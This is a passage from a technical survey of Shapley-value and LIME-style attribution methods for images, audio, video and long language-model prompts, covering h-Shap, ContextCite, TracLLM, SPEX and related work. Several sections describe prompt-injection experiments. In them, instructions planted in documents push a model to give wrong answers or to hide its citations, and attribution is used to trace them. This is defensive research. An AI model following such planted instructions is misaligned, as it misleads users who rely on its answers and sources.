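h-Shap makes at most 16 calls per level for each relevant final region. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes six levels to reach patches of 16 by 16. If one patch matters, h-Shap needs 96 calls, and if ten matter, it needs at most 960. KernelSHAP would need at least 4,095 masks to score all 4,096 patches.

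The result equals the Shapley values if the model returns 1 whenever at least one relevant region is visible and 0 otherwise. This rule, from the example with twenty copies, suits tasks such as finding infected cells in a blood sample, where one cell is enough for a positive result. Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on crosses among other shapes, malaria cells and green traffic lights. It located these objects more accurately than other Shapley-based methods and was ten to a hundred times faster. The researchers chose all three tasks to fit the rule, so the results may not carry over to classifiers that combine evidence from several places.

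The method can fail completely when no region affects the output on its own. Suppose v = 12ABC, and units A, B and C lie in three different quarters of a picture. In the first round, each of these quarters gets 4, so the method keeps all three. In the next round, it examines A's quarter with B and C masked, so the output is always 0 and it drops every part. The same happens in the other two quarters. The partition explainer avoids this because it also tests each part with the others present, which is one reason it needs more calls.

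The explanation fails in the same way when the minimum size is smaller than the object. In one malaria image, it failed at 5 by 5 pixels because the network couldn't recognise a cell from such a small piece. Teneggi and colleagues suggest trying progressively smaller sizes to find where this happens. Because an object can also lie across the border between quarters, they propose shifting the grid several times and averaging the results.

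### Sound

Audio often has 16,000 samples per second, so a minute has 960,000 features. Each sample is one measurement of air pressure and has no pitch or meaning by itself. The table compares samples with three larger units for one minute of music.

| Unit | n | What the explanation can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sample | 960,000 | nothing, but no single unit is audible as a sound |
| Half-second segment | 120 | a voice and a guitar that sound at the same time |
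| Spectrogram patch: half a second in one of ten frequency bands | 1,200 | sounds that share a band |
| Separated source: voice, drums, bass, everything else | 4 | one moment from another |

A spectrogram shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, and it can be divided into patches much as a photograph can. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2017) adapted LIME to music as SLIME, which can group the input by time segment, frequency band or a combination of both. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer's audioLIME (2020) instead uses software to separate a recording into sources, then scores each source with LIME. The user can listen to the sources that mattered most, whereas a patch of a spectrogram usually sounds like a filtered fragment.

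With four sources there are only 16 masks, so exact Shapley values take 16 model calls. Dividing each source into half-second segments would also show when each source matters, but it would raise the number of features to 480.

Separation software is imperfect and may leave a faint copy of the voice in the track for everything else, a problem that patches don't have. Suppose a classifier detects singing and this faint copy is enough to trigger it. Either track alone then produces the full output, so each gets half of the credit, although the classifier responds only to the voice. The explanation is correct for the tracks as separated, but the label "everything else" is wrong because that track also contains some of the voice. The user can't discover this from a recording that sounds convincing, so they also need to listen to the tracks with low attributions.

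The baseline also matters for audio. Replacing half a second of sound with silence can produce a click at each end, which may affect the model's output. Fading the sound out and back in reduces this problem, but a long silence in the middle of a song may still be unlike anything in the training data.

### Frames against words

Video paired with text adds another difficulty, because the two have very different numbers of units. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) studied six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each frame as one unit, and did the same for each word, number or punctuation mark in the question and answers. They removed frames by turning them black and words by replacing them with blank spaces. They estimated Shapley values for the score of the correct answer from 5,000 masks per question, on 50 to 60 questions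 from each of four data sets. The experiments took about 7,200 hours of GPU time in total.

Pollard and Wray compare the video, question and answers in two ways. The first adds up the absolute values of the attributions in each part, and the second takes their average per unit. Each part's share is its percentage of the three parts' combined total or combined averages, so an equal share is a third on both measures. The table shows the video's share for four of the models on EgoSchema, a data set of three-minute first-person videos.

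| Model | Frames | Share by total | Share by average per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| LongVA | 128 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

VideoLLaMA3 relies most on video by the first measure. VideoLLaMA2 ranks last by that measure but first by the second. Pollard and Wray conclude that most of the models make too little use of video, and that individual frames count for much less than words. The second conclusion depends heavily on the choice of units. Neighbouring frames are often nearly identical, so they share the credit for the same information. If a model receives twice as many frames from the same video and the video's total importance stays the same, the average importance per frame falls by half.

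The share by total has the opposite problem, because estimation errors add up when the calculation ignores signs. If 180 frames have no effect and each estimate is typically off by 0.01, the absolute values add up to about 1.4, although the true total is zero. An EgoSchema question has on average about 24 words, plus 109 in the answers. With 180 frames, that is 313 units, so 5,000 masks give only about 16 per unit. Pollard and Wray checked that 5,000 masks were enough on a model with 10 frames, so the error may be larger for models with many more frames.

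Some of their results could reflect such errors. Frames with almost the same content sometimes got very different attributions. The ranking of frames by attribution also had almost no correlation with Google Gemini's ranking of their relevance to the question. Pollard and Wray take this to mean that the models often focus on irrelevant frames, but noisy estimates would produce much the same results.

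The attributions do contain some information, however. When Pollard and Wray removed the frames with negative attributions, VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema rose from 70% to 82%. This doesn't show that a user could improve the model this way, because computing those attributions required knowing the correct answer.

Removing the whole video or the whole question avoids the problem of counting units. Without the video, VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema fell from 70% to 44%, so the video matters a lot even though the average frame has little effect. Without the question, its accuracy fell only to 64%, and LLaVA-Video's rose from 72% to 76%, which is just two more correct answers out of 50. The small effect of removing the question supports Pollard and Wray's criticism that models can often choose among the answers without being given the question.

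They also added wrong answers taken from other questions. The share for answer words, based on the average attribution per word, then fell, while the shares for video and question rose. This could again be partly due to the number of units, since the extra answers contain many words that hardly matter. Removing the video is a more direct test, and its results were mixed. With ten extra answers, the accuracy VideoLLaMA3 lost without the video grew from 26 to 40 points on EgoSchema but shrank from 20 to 15 on LVBench, where videos last about an hour.

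To compare video with text, one could treat the video, the question and the answers as three units. This gives eight masks, and the units' Shapley values are exact and don't depend on the number of frames or words. Pollard and Wray already report accuracy for five of the eight masks. To also find out which frames mattered, one could split only the video further, as the partition explainer does, without changing the totals for the three units.

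## How do these methods cope with long texts given to language models?

Text is easier to divide into units than an image because it already consists of words, sentences, paragraphs and sections. However, SHAP and LIME need a numerical output, and language models return text. A longer text also has more units to score, and each model call takes more computation.

### Turning an answer into a number

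Most methods keep the model's original answer and measure how probable it remains when part of the text is missing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a user asks a model when a long contract ends, and the answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The answer's probability is then 0.36. If deleting one sentence of the contract lowers this to 0.04, the answer depended heavily on that sentence. For each mask, the program gives the model the masked contract followed by the original answer. A single pass yields the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, so the model doesn't have to generate a new answer.

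Long answers have tiny probabilities. If an answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its total probability is less than one in a billion. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the negative log-perplexity, the average logarithm of the token probabilities. It is about −0.1 for this answer and would be the same for an answer twice as long with the same probability per token.

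An explanation can change depending on whether it measures an answer's probability or the logarithm of that probability. Suppose each of two sentences makes an answer ten times as probable, so that its probability is 0.001 with neither sentence, 0.01 with one and 0.1 with both. On the logarithmic scale the two effects add up, and a linear surrogate fits them exactly. On the probability scale, whichever sentence is added second raises the probability by 0.09, ten times as much as the first.

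All these scores depend on the exact wording. If a masked contract leads the model to write "31 March" instead of "March 31", the original answer becomes less probable even though the meaning is the same. A program can instead generate a new answer for each mask and measure its similarity to the original answer. This also works for commercial models that don't reveal the probability of a given text. For such models, *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the BLEU score, which counts the word sequences that two texts share, so a change of wording still lowers the score.

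A user may want to explain only one statement in a long answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, compute the probability of that statement given the masked text and everything the model wrote before it. They note that this can hide a statement's source. If the answer is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the second statement may appear to have no source in the text, because the model can still work out the age from the first statement, which is not masked.

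Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. In another of their examples, a text says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. The attribution for Charlie's sentence then includes the effect of a false statement absent from the original text, that John sometimes visits San Francisco.

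### What one explanation costs

The table compares four ways of dividing a prompt of 13,000 tokens and 500 sentences. The budget is 4 × n × log₂ n masks for n units, which follows the n log n rate discussed in the section on estimation. For sentences, this is about 36 masks each, fewer than the 100 per unit in the benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues. A typical mask keeps half of the text, so each model call processes about 6,500 tokens.

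| Units | n | Model calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections, with every mask | 5 | 32 | 0.2 million |
| Passages of 100 words | 100 | 2,700 | 17 million |
| Sentences | 500 | 18,000 | 117 million |
| Tokens | 13,000 | 711,000 | 4.6 billion |

For every dollar a provider charges per million input tokens, explaining one answer costs $0.21 if the features are sections, $117 if they are sentences and $4,600 if they are tokens. Doubling the length of the text more than quadruples the cost for sentences, because there are twice as many sentences and each call includes twice as much text.

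Prefix caching saves little computation when prompts are masked at random. The server stores the model's internal results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them for any later prompt that starts with exactly the same tokens, but random masks rarely produce the same beginning. Two masks agree on the first sentence half of the time, and on the first ten about once in a thousand. Even among 18,000 masks, the best match for a new mask typically agrees with it on only about the first 14 of the 500 sentences, so caching saves roughly 3% of the computation.

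Caching helps much more with masks that remove a single sentence. Each of these masks shares everything before that sentence with the full prompt, so caching saves about half of the reading on average. A program could also choose masks with long shared beginnings, but these would give less information about the sentences they share.

Wu and Deng (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Token Economics*, consider whether a service could use Shapley-style values while answering users, for example to decide which parts of a text to keep in memory. They conclude that this would require approximating the values, spreading the computation over many requests, or adding special support to the serving system.

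### ContextCite

ContextCite needs far fewer calls because it assumes that only a few sentences matter for any one statement. It works as follows:

1. Divide the text into sentences.
2. Draw 32 random masks, each of which keeps or removes every sentence with equal probability.
3. Delete the removed sentences, compute the probability p of the original statement, and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
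4. Fit a linear surrogate with Lasso and use its weights as attributions.

This is LIME with the same weight for every mask. For the 500 sentences above, 32 masks would take about 200,000 input tokens instead of 117 million. Lasso can work with so few masks because it sets most coefficients to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of masks needed grows in proportion to k × log n, where k is the number of sentences that affect the statement and n is the total number of sentences. If the text doubles from 500 to 1,000 sentences and k stays the same, the number of masks needed rises by only 11%.

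One study tested the assumption that a model's statement depends on only a few sentences of the text, by removing one sentence at a time in news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles. Few sentences changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more, even in texts with many sentences. However, this test misses sentences that repeat each other.

With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or outperformed scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and the removal of single sentences. The test measured how far the statement's log-probability fell when the highest-scoring sentences were removed. ContextCite also outperformed a version of KernelSHAP on this test, especially with few masks. This doesn't show that KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values badly, because the test only measures the effect of removing the top sentences from an otherwise complete text.

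ContextCite can also locate a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in a text to control the model's answer. For Llama-3-8B, the hidden instruction received the highest attribution in 90 of 91 successful attacks. For the smaller Phi-3-mini, it received the highest attribution in 90% of one set of about 20 attacks and 85% of another set of similar size.

Repetition is a more serious problem. Long documents often repeat their main points in the summary, the body and the conclusion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear surrogate to fail when many sentences contain the same information, as in the example with twenty copies of one clue. Suppose a report states a figure in five places and any one of them is enough for the answer. A random mask has a 1 in 32 chance of removing all five. In 36% of runs, none of the 32 masks would remove all five, and the explanation would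 show no effect for the sentences that determined the answer.

Single words are harder to score than sentences. In a test on questions about short paragraphs, word-level attributions predicted the effect of new masks less accurately than sentence-level attributions did. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words and that words depend more strongly on each other than sentences do. They also expect that scoring words may require more masks.

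### Starting with passages

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) saves model calls by examining only part of the text in detail. It first estimates Shapley values for whole passages, then scores the sentences within passages above a threshold, and finally scores the words within the highest-scoring sentences. MExGen (Paes and colleagues, 2024) also starts with paragraphs and then refines them into sentences or words, according to Kang and colleagues.

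TextGenSHAP generates an answer for each mask instead of fixing one in advance, and it treats the units as voters electing an answer. To save time, it stores every answer generated so far and checks in one pass whether the model would produce any of them for the next mask. It generates a new answer token by token only if the check fails. The method counts only increases in an answer's probability, so its attributions no longer have to add up to the total change.

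One test used two T5 models, ten documents per question and 100 random orders. Ordinary permutation sampling took 12 to 20 hours to explain one answer at the token level, while TextGenSHAP took about an hour or less. Enouen and colleagues consider 10 orders sufficient, which cut the time for the larger model to five minutes. With an architecture that encodes each document separately, scoring whole documents took less than ten seconds.

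Enouen and colleagues also used the attributions to rank search results for the same questions. On Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, a summary score for retrieving relevant passages rose from 84.2 to 88.5, but ranking by attention reached 88.4. On a second data set, with the original relevance labels, the score fell from 80.2 to 77.3. They blame the sparse labels, and the score did rise when they added labels produced by a language model.

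Working from passages down to words carries the same risk as the equivalent approach for images. If twenty passages contain the same fact, each has a Shapley value of 5% of the total. A 10% threshold would remove all of them, and the program would never search them for the sentence behind the answer.

### Searching for the passages behind an answer

TracLLM looks for a fixed number of passages, K, and uses no threshold. Its designers give the example of Google's AI Overviews, which once advised a user to add glue to pizza sauce because its sources included a joke from Reddit. Someone investigating such an answer needs to find the joke and may not care about the rest of the text. With K = 5 and a text of 200 passages, the search runs as follows:

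1. Keep halving the text until there are more than five groups, which gives eight groups of 25 passages.
2. Score each group, for example with its Shapley value, and discard all but the best five.
3. Halve each remaining group and score the halves, without the discarded passages in the prompt.
4. Repeat until each of the five groups is a single passage.

The search has six rounds with at most ten groups each. With 20 random orders per round, it takes at most about 1,200 calls to estimate the Shapley values, compared with 4,000 for scoring all 200 passages directly. The prompts also get shorter after every round. Because the program tests each group together with the other remaining groups, it can find passages that work only in combination, which h-Shap would miss in an image.

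Wang and colleagues average only the largest 20% of a group's effects over the sampled orders, and they take the highest score from three methods. The results are no longer Shapley values. In the earlier example v = 4A + 2B + 4AB, averaging only the largest effects would give A 8 and B 6, which add up to 14, although the whole output is 10. This is acceptable for finding passages, but the scores are not shares of the answer.

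They also prove that the search with ordinary Shapley values finds every responsible passage in two cases, provided K is at least the number of these passages. In the first case, the model gives the answer only if all the responsible passages are present. In the second, any one of them is enough. Many real answers fit neither case, such as one that needs a definition from one page and either of two figures from other pages.

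To measure accuracy, Wang and colleagues picked five random places in each document and at each one hid an instruction to give a wrong answer. The table shows the results for stories averaging 18,409 words, divided into 100-word passages. Precision is the share of the listed passages that contained part of a hidden instruction, and recall is the share of all such passages that the list included.

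| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.21 | 0.18 | 464 |
| Shapley values, 5 orders | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1,043 |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 0.93 | 0.82 | 4,280 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.78 | 0.69 | 648 |
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 0.84 | 645 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.95 | 0.83 | 5 |

TracLLM was as accurate as Shapley values from 20 orders in less than a sixth of the time. But the method in the last row had almost identical results to TracLLM and took five seconds. It gives the model one passage at a time and checks how probable the answer is. This works here because each hidden instruction is enough on its own to produce the wrong answer. Removing one passage at a time fails because the four remaining copies of the instruction still produce that answer.

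The five-second method, which scores each passage on its own, works poorly when the answer depends on two passages together. In one test, one passage gave Bob's favourite phrase and another contained an instruction to output it. The five-second method found 14% of the responsible passages, compared with 95% for TracLLM. It might therefore be sensible to start with the five-second method and use the longer search only if no single passage is enough to produce the answer.

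All these tests use planted text so that researchers know the correct explanation. A planted instruction has a strong effect and occupies a few passages. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the methods would explain an answer such as "the company's outlook is poor", which may depend on dozens of weak signals. With K = 5, the program would still return five passages for such an answer.

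The same research group later proposed *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a faster method that uses the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others. It averages only the highest weights in each passage and repeats this for random subsets of the text. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, its precision and recall were both 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM, and it took about 10 seconds instead of more than 100. But it needs access to the model's internals. For a closed model, the user has to run an open one instead, and the attention weights then describe the open model. Attention can also be unreliable. In the ContextCite experiments, a simpler attention score came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

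### Causes and supporting evidence

Someone checking an answer may want text that supports it, which is not always the text that caused it. If a model misreads a sentence, attribution should point to that sentence even though it doesn't support the answer. If the model learned a fact in training, the sentence that states it may get an attribution of zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore warn users not to read a low attribution as a lack of support.

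A model can also list its own sources in a single call. In the TracLLM experiments on false documents planted in search results, GPT-4o's citations had a precision of 0.88 on two data sets, compared with 0.89 and 0.80 for TracLLM. When each planted document also contained an instruction not to cite it, GPT-4o's precision fell to 0.50 and 0.55. Citations may be good enough for finding support in trustworthy documents, but an attacker can manipulate them.

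### Attributions for single tokens

A sentence can contain several facts, so a user who wants the source of a particular year or name may need smaller units. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values for the tokens of a prompt by random sampling, which quickly becomes expensive for long texts. TokenShapley, a different method despite its name, avoids masked runs of the language model altogether. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, proceed as follows:

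1. For each token in the text, store the token together with a vector that represents the words before it.
2. For the answer token in question, compute the vector for the words before it and find the K stored vectors nearest to it.
3. Let these neighbours vote on whether the next token should be the one in the answer, with closer neighbours counting for more.
4. Compute each stored token's Shapley value for the outcome of the vote, which is 1 if the answer's token wins and 0 otherwise.

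An exact algorithm for this kind of vote takes on the order of N² steps for N tokens, instead of 2ᴺ. Xiao and colleagues report 11 to 23% higher accuracy than earlier methods on two data sets for token-level attribution. On Natural Questions, precision improved by only about 3.2%.

The values are exact for the vote, not for the language model. A token can raise the chance of a correct vote only if it is identical to the token in the answer. In the age example, TokenShapley could therefore give no positive attribution to "1990" as the source of "34". This makes it better suited to copied names and numbers than to conclusions.

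### Exact values for a few headings

Exact Shapley values are practical to compute even for a long document if the units are large enough. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) explain risk scores that ChatGPT-5.2 gave to the annual reports of American companies. They treat all the text under a heading as one unit. The section on risk factors fills about 13.5 pages on average but has only about five headings, which makes 32 masks, one for each combination of headings.

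Their first example is the report that Silicon Valley Bank filed for 2022, shortly before it collapsed. Its risk section has six headings, so there are 64 combinations. The model gave the full text a risk score of 10 out of 10, which the Shapley values divide as follows:

| Heading | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 |
| Operational | 1.02 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 |
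| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 |
| General | 0.22 |

These are averages over 30 runs, each of which took about 10 seconds. That is surprisingly fast for 64 readings of a long document. According to the prompt in the appendix, Chen and Guo gave the model the complete text once and asked it to list the scores for all 64 combinations of headings, without ever removing any text. The value function is therefore the model's own estimate of how it would score a partial document, and the procedure does not check whether it would really give those scores.

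The prompt also told the model to give generic statements a score of 0 and company-specific risks high scores. This instruction may partly explain the small attribution for the general heading.

In a second procedure, Chen and Guo did give the model partly replaced documents. They compared the 2020 and 2021 reports of the shoe company Crocs, using the older text as the baseline, and had the model score each combination of old and new text separately. Each run took about two minutes. The score for the change in risk was 5.33, of which financial and accounting risks contributed 2.80 and the economy −0.70. They link the financial and accounting contribution to debt from an acquisition, and the economy's contribution to the easing of the pandemic.

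Whether headings are fine enough depends on the question. A regulator can use them to compare two banks if both reports use the same headings. When Chen and Guo sorted Wells Fargo's risk factors under a common set of headings, the bank's attribution for credit rose from 2.16 to 3.18, mainly because some mortgage risks moved under that heading. Comparing the banks by their original headings would have understated Wells Fargo's credit risk relative to Silicon Valley Bank's.

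An investor who asks what made Silicon Valley Bank look risky learns less, because "Market and liquidity" covers five separate risk factors, from interest rates to the market for company mergers. Chen and Guo support their reading by quoting a passage about the bank's interest rate spread, but their method did not score that passage. Exact Owen values for the five factors would take 1,024 masks, since each of the 32 combinations of factors has to appear with each of the 32 combinations of the other five headings. For a 13,000-token text, this is about 6.7 million input tokens, a small fraction of the number needed to score 500 sentences.

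Some questions are better answered with a few small units than with a few large ones. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) examines which ambiguous phrases make a model's answer uncertain. In the question "How tall is the tallest building in the city?", it treats only two phrases as units. The method clarifies phrases instead of removing them, and its value function is the resulting fall in the answer's uncertainty. The number of units depends on how many phrases are ambiguous, not on the length of the text. But another language model has to find those phrases, and any it overlooks can't receive an attribution.

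### Contexts of 100,000 tokens or more

Current models accept much longer texts than these experiments used. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts the usual limit for leading models at about 256,000 tokens or more, and Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested models with up to a million. The ContextCite evaluation used texts of less than 8,192 tokens, and TextGenSHAP handled up to 20,000. The longest texts in the TracLLM timings had 40,000 words. In a test on a single text of that length, ordinary Shapley sampling took 18 times as long as TracLLM.

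A prompt of 256,000 tokens has about 10,000 sentences at the same average length as before. With 4 × n × log₂ n masks, explaining one answer would take around 67 billion input tokens. ContextCite's 32 masks would take about 4 million, but they can identify the sentences the answer depends on only if there are few of them. This is probably the case when a model looks up a date in a contract, but probably not when it summarises 300 pages of testimony.

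Very long texts also make it harder to interpret what a mask does. Removing half of the sentences takes away information, but it also makes the text much shorter, which may help the model. Huang and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed considerably when they extended their tests from 128,000 tokens to a million. In the ContextCite experiments, Llama-3-8B answered questions more accurately when it received only the sentences with the highest attributions. An irrelevant passage could therefore get a negative attribution just because it makes the text longer.

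A user can test for such problems by setting aside some masks and checking how well the explanation predicts the model's output on them, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend. Twenty extra masks of a 256,000-token prompt take about 2.6 million input tokens. If the predictions are poor, more masks may help, but the model's answer may also depend on too many sentences or on combinations of sentences that a linear surrogate can't represent.

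## Does one number per unit still describe the model when units interact?

Words can change each other's effect even in a short sentence. Kang and colleagues give the example of a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Either "never" or "fails" alone would make the sentence negative, but together they make it positive. Methods that give each word one number assign positive attributions to both, so "fails" appears to be positive on its own.

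Some invented scores show how this happens. Suppose that masking the two words changes a model's sentiment score as follows:

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 2 |
| only "never" | −4 |
| only "fails" | −4 |
| both | 6 |

Each word lowers the score by 6 if it arrives first and raises it by 10 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. The two values add up to the rise from 2 with neither word to 6 with both. A reader who subtracts 2 for a missing "never" would expect a score of 4, but the model gives −4.

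### Measuring an interaction

An interaction index gives a number to sets of units as well as to single units. For a pair, it starts from the effect of both together minus their separate effects. Here, "never" and "fails" together raise the score by 4, while each alone lowers it by 6, so the interaction is 4 + 6 + 6 = 16. The score is then 2, minus 6 if "never" is present, minus 6 if "fails" is present, plus 16 if both are present. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, call these terms AND relationships, because a term counts only when all its units are present. A sum with one term for every set of units reproduces the model's output on every mask.

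The sign of an interaction can show whether two units complement or duplicate each other, which Shapley values do not show. Suppose two units are worth 1 in total. Each gets a Shapley value of 0.5 whether both are required or either one is enough, but the interaction is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Kang and colleagues found both kinds when a model described a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball. Patches of the dog and the ball had positive interactions, while different parts of the dog had negative ones, which suggests that they carried overlapping information.

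With three or more units, the joint effect of a pair can depend on the others. In the model v = 12ABC, A and B have no joint effect without C and a joint effect of 12 with it. Different indices summarise this differently:

| Index | Interaction of A and B |
|---|---|
| AND term (Möbius coefficient) | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 6 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 6 |
| Shapley–Taylor index, limited to pairs | 4 |

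The AND representation assigns all 12 to the set of three. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices average a pair's joint effect over the masks of the other units. Their weights generally differ but are the same here. Shapley–Taylor divides the 12 equally among the three pairs. An interaction score therefore depends on the chosen rule, just as a single unit's attribution does.

The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of units. A hundred units have 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million sets of four. Kang and colleagues note that benchmarks for methods that score every set used at most 20 units. In their own tests, they could run such methods on pairs for up to 63 units, triples for up to 31 and sets of four for up to 15.

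### How SPEX searches for interactions

Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX (Spectral Explainer), avoids scoring every set of units by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It writes the value function as a sum of parity terms, each with its own set of units and a coefficient. A term adds its coefficient if the mask keeps an even number of its units and subtracts it if the number is odd.

The scores for "never" and "fails" need three such terms, one for each word with a coefficient of −1 and one for the pair with a coefficient of 4. When the mask keeps both words, each single-word term contributes 1 and the pair term contributes 4, for a total of 6. When it keeps only one word, the single-word terms cancel, leaving −4 from the pair term.

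Any value function can be represented this way, with 2ⁿ coefficients for n units, one for each set of units. With 1,000 units, there are about 8 trillion coefficients for sets of five alone. But Kang and colleagues report that for neural networks most coefficients are close to zero, a property called sparsity, and that the large ones usually belong to small sets.

*Learning to Understand* (2024), a forerunner of SPEX, searched for AND terms instead and also found that a few were enough to bring R² close to 1. But according to Kang and colleagues, its algorithm fails in practice because it amplifies small variations in the output. Computing the AND term for ten units involves adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent error of about 0.01, the term's error is about 0.3. When there are ten units in total, a parity coefficient averages the same outputs, so its error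 is only about 0.0003.

SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps:

1. Run the model on 256 masks with a special structure. A short calculation turns the outputs into 256 sums, or bins, and each parity term falls into one bin at random. If there are 80 large coefficients, nearly three quarters of them will have no other large coefficient in their bin.
2. Repeat the runs with certain units flipped, so that the masks remove them where they kept them before and vice versa. A term changes sign if it contains an odd number of flipped units, and the pattern of sign changes identifies the term.
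3. Do the same with two other random assignments to bins. Subtract every identified term from all its bins, which may leave a single large term in bins that previously held two.

To illustrate the second step, suppose eight units are numbered from 0 to 7 in binary (000 to 111), and the term in a bin contains just one unit. The step flips all units whose first digit is 1, then all those whose second digit is 1, then all those whose third digit is 1. If the sign changes only the first and third times, the unit must be 101, or number 5. Three flips are enough to distinguish eight units, and ten are enough for 1,000.

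Terms with several units need more flips, and the smaller terms in the bin can make some signs wrong. SPEX therefore takes its flips from a BCH code, an error-correcting code used to repair messages damaged in transmission. At the code strength Kang and colleagues chose, the basic decoder identifies a term if its units and the wrong signs total at most five.

The number of model calls is approximately

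C × 2ᵇ × t × log₂ n

where C is the number of assignments to bins, 2ᵇ is the number of bins and t is the strength of the code. With the paper's settings of C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, this is about 38,000 calls for 1,000 units. The program actually uses 43,008, because the codes come in fixed sizes and 1,000 units is just above the limit for one of them. Doubling the number of units adds only about 3,840 calls. For a small input, the same settings are wasteful. They specify 16,128 calls for 8 to 11 units, which have at most 2,048 different masks.

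### How ProxySPEX uses fewer calls

Tens of thousands of calls are too many for most users of a large language model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number by also assuming a hierarchy, in which a set with a large coefficient usually has smaller subsets with large coefficients too. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw random masks and run the model on them.
2. Fit boosted decision trees that predict the outputs from the masks.
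3. Convert the trees into parity terms and keep those with the largest coefficients.
4. Re-estimate these coefficients by regression if this lowers the error in cross-validation.

Decision trees suit a hierarchy because they choose one split at a time. In the example, "never" has a small effect on average, so a tree can split on it first and then split on "fails" in each branch, where its effect shows up. If only the pair had a coefficient, neither word would affect the average score. Splitting on either word first would not improve the fit, so the tree could miss the interaction.

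To test the assumption, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until its R² exceeded 0.9. They listed the terms with the largest coefficients, removed one unit at a time from each term, and checked whether the remaining units also formed a term on the list. On average, they did more than 80% of the time. This somewhat overstates the hierarchy, because removing the only unit from a single-unit term leaves the constant term, which is usually large. A stricter measure requiring every subset of a term to be on the list declined as the list grew, but still supported a hierarchy.

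On these two tasks, ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. The speedup was smaller because fitting the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast for a small language model and five times as fast for a larger model that matches images with captions. The trees did poorly in a simulation that had terms for ten random sets of five units but none for their subsets.

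### How well do the explanations predict the output?

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with LIME, SHAP and several interaction indices. For each input, they drew 10,000 new masks that kept or removed each unit with equal probability, and measured each explanation's R² on them. They explained DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B on two question-answering data sets. DROP questions require counting and arithmetic, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles. The last column is for Faith-Banzhaf, an index that here fits a term for every unit and every pair.

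| Data and units | Number of units | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, words | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 | too slow |
| Film reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | too slow |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| DROP, words | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 | too slow |
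| DROP, words | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | too slow |

One number per word accounts for more than half of the variation in the film-review scores, even for the longest reviews, but it accounts for less in most of the question-answering groups. An equally weighted linear fit scored almost the same as LIME in nearly every group, so the linear formula, rather than LIME's proximity weights, probably limits the fit.

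But longer inputs don't necessarily make interactions more important. SPEX's lead over LIME was largest on HotpotQA questions, which had only 8 to 15 sentences, and it narrowed from 0.26 on the short reviews to 0.12 on the very long ones. Pairwise interactions alone gave most of the benefit for inputs of 32 to 63 units, and on HotpotQA they did slightly better than SPEX.

SPEX's advantage also depends on using many masks. Butler and colleagues compared the methods using 2 × n × log₂ n to 8 × n × log₂ n masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 sentences. In the earlier comparison, SPEX had used about 31,000 for inputs of that size. Only towards the top of the smaller range was SPEX competitive with a plain Lasso, which gives each unit one number.

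Butler and colleagues then used each explanation to pick the units whose removal would most change the model's output. With the largest number of model calls, SPEX beat the Lasso only on the film reviews. A user who can run a few thousand calls may therefore do better with one number per unit than with SPEX.

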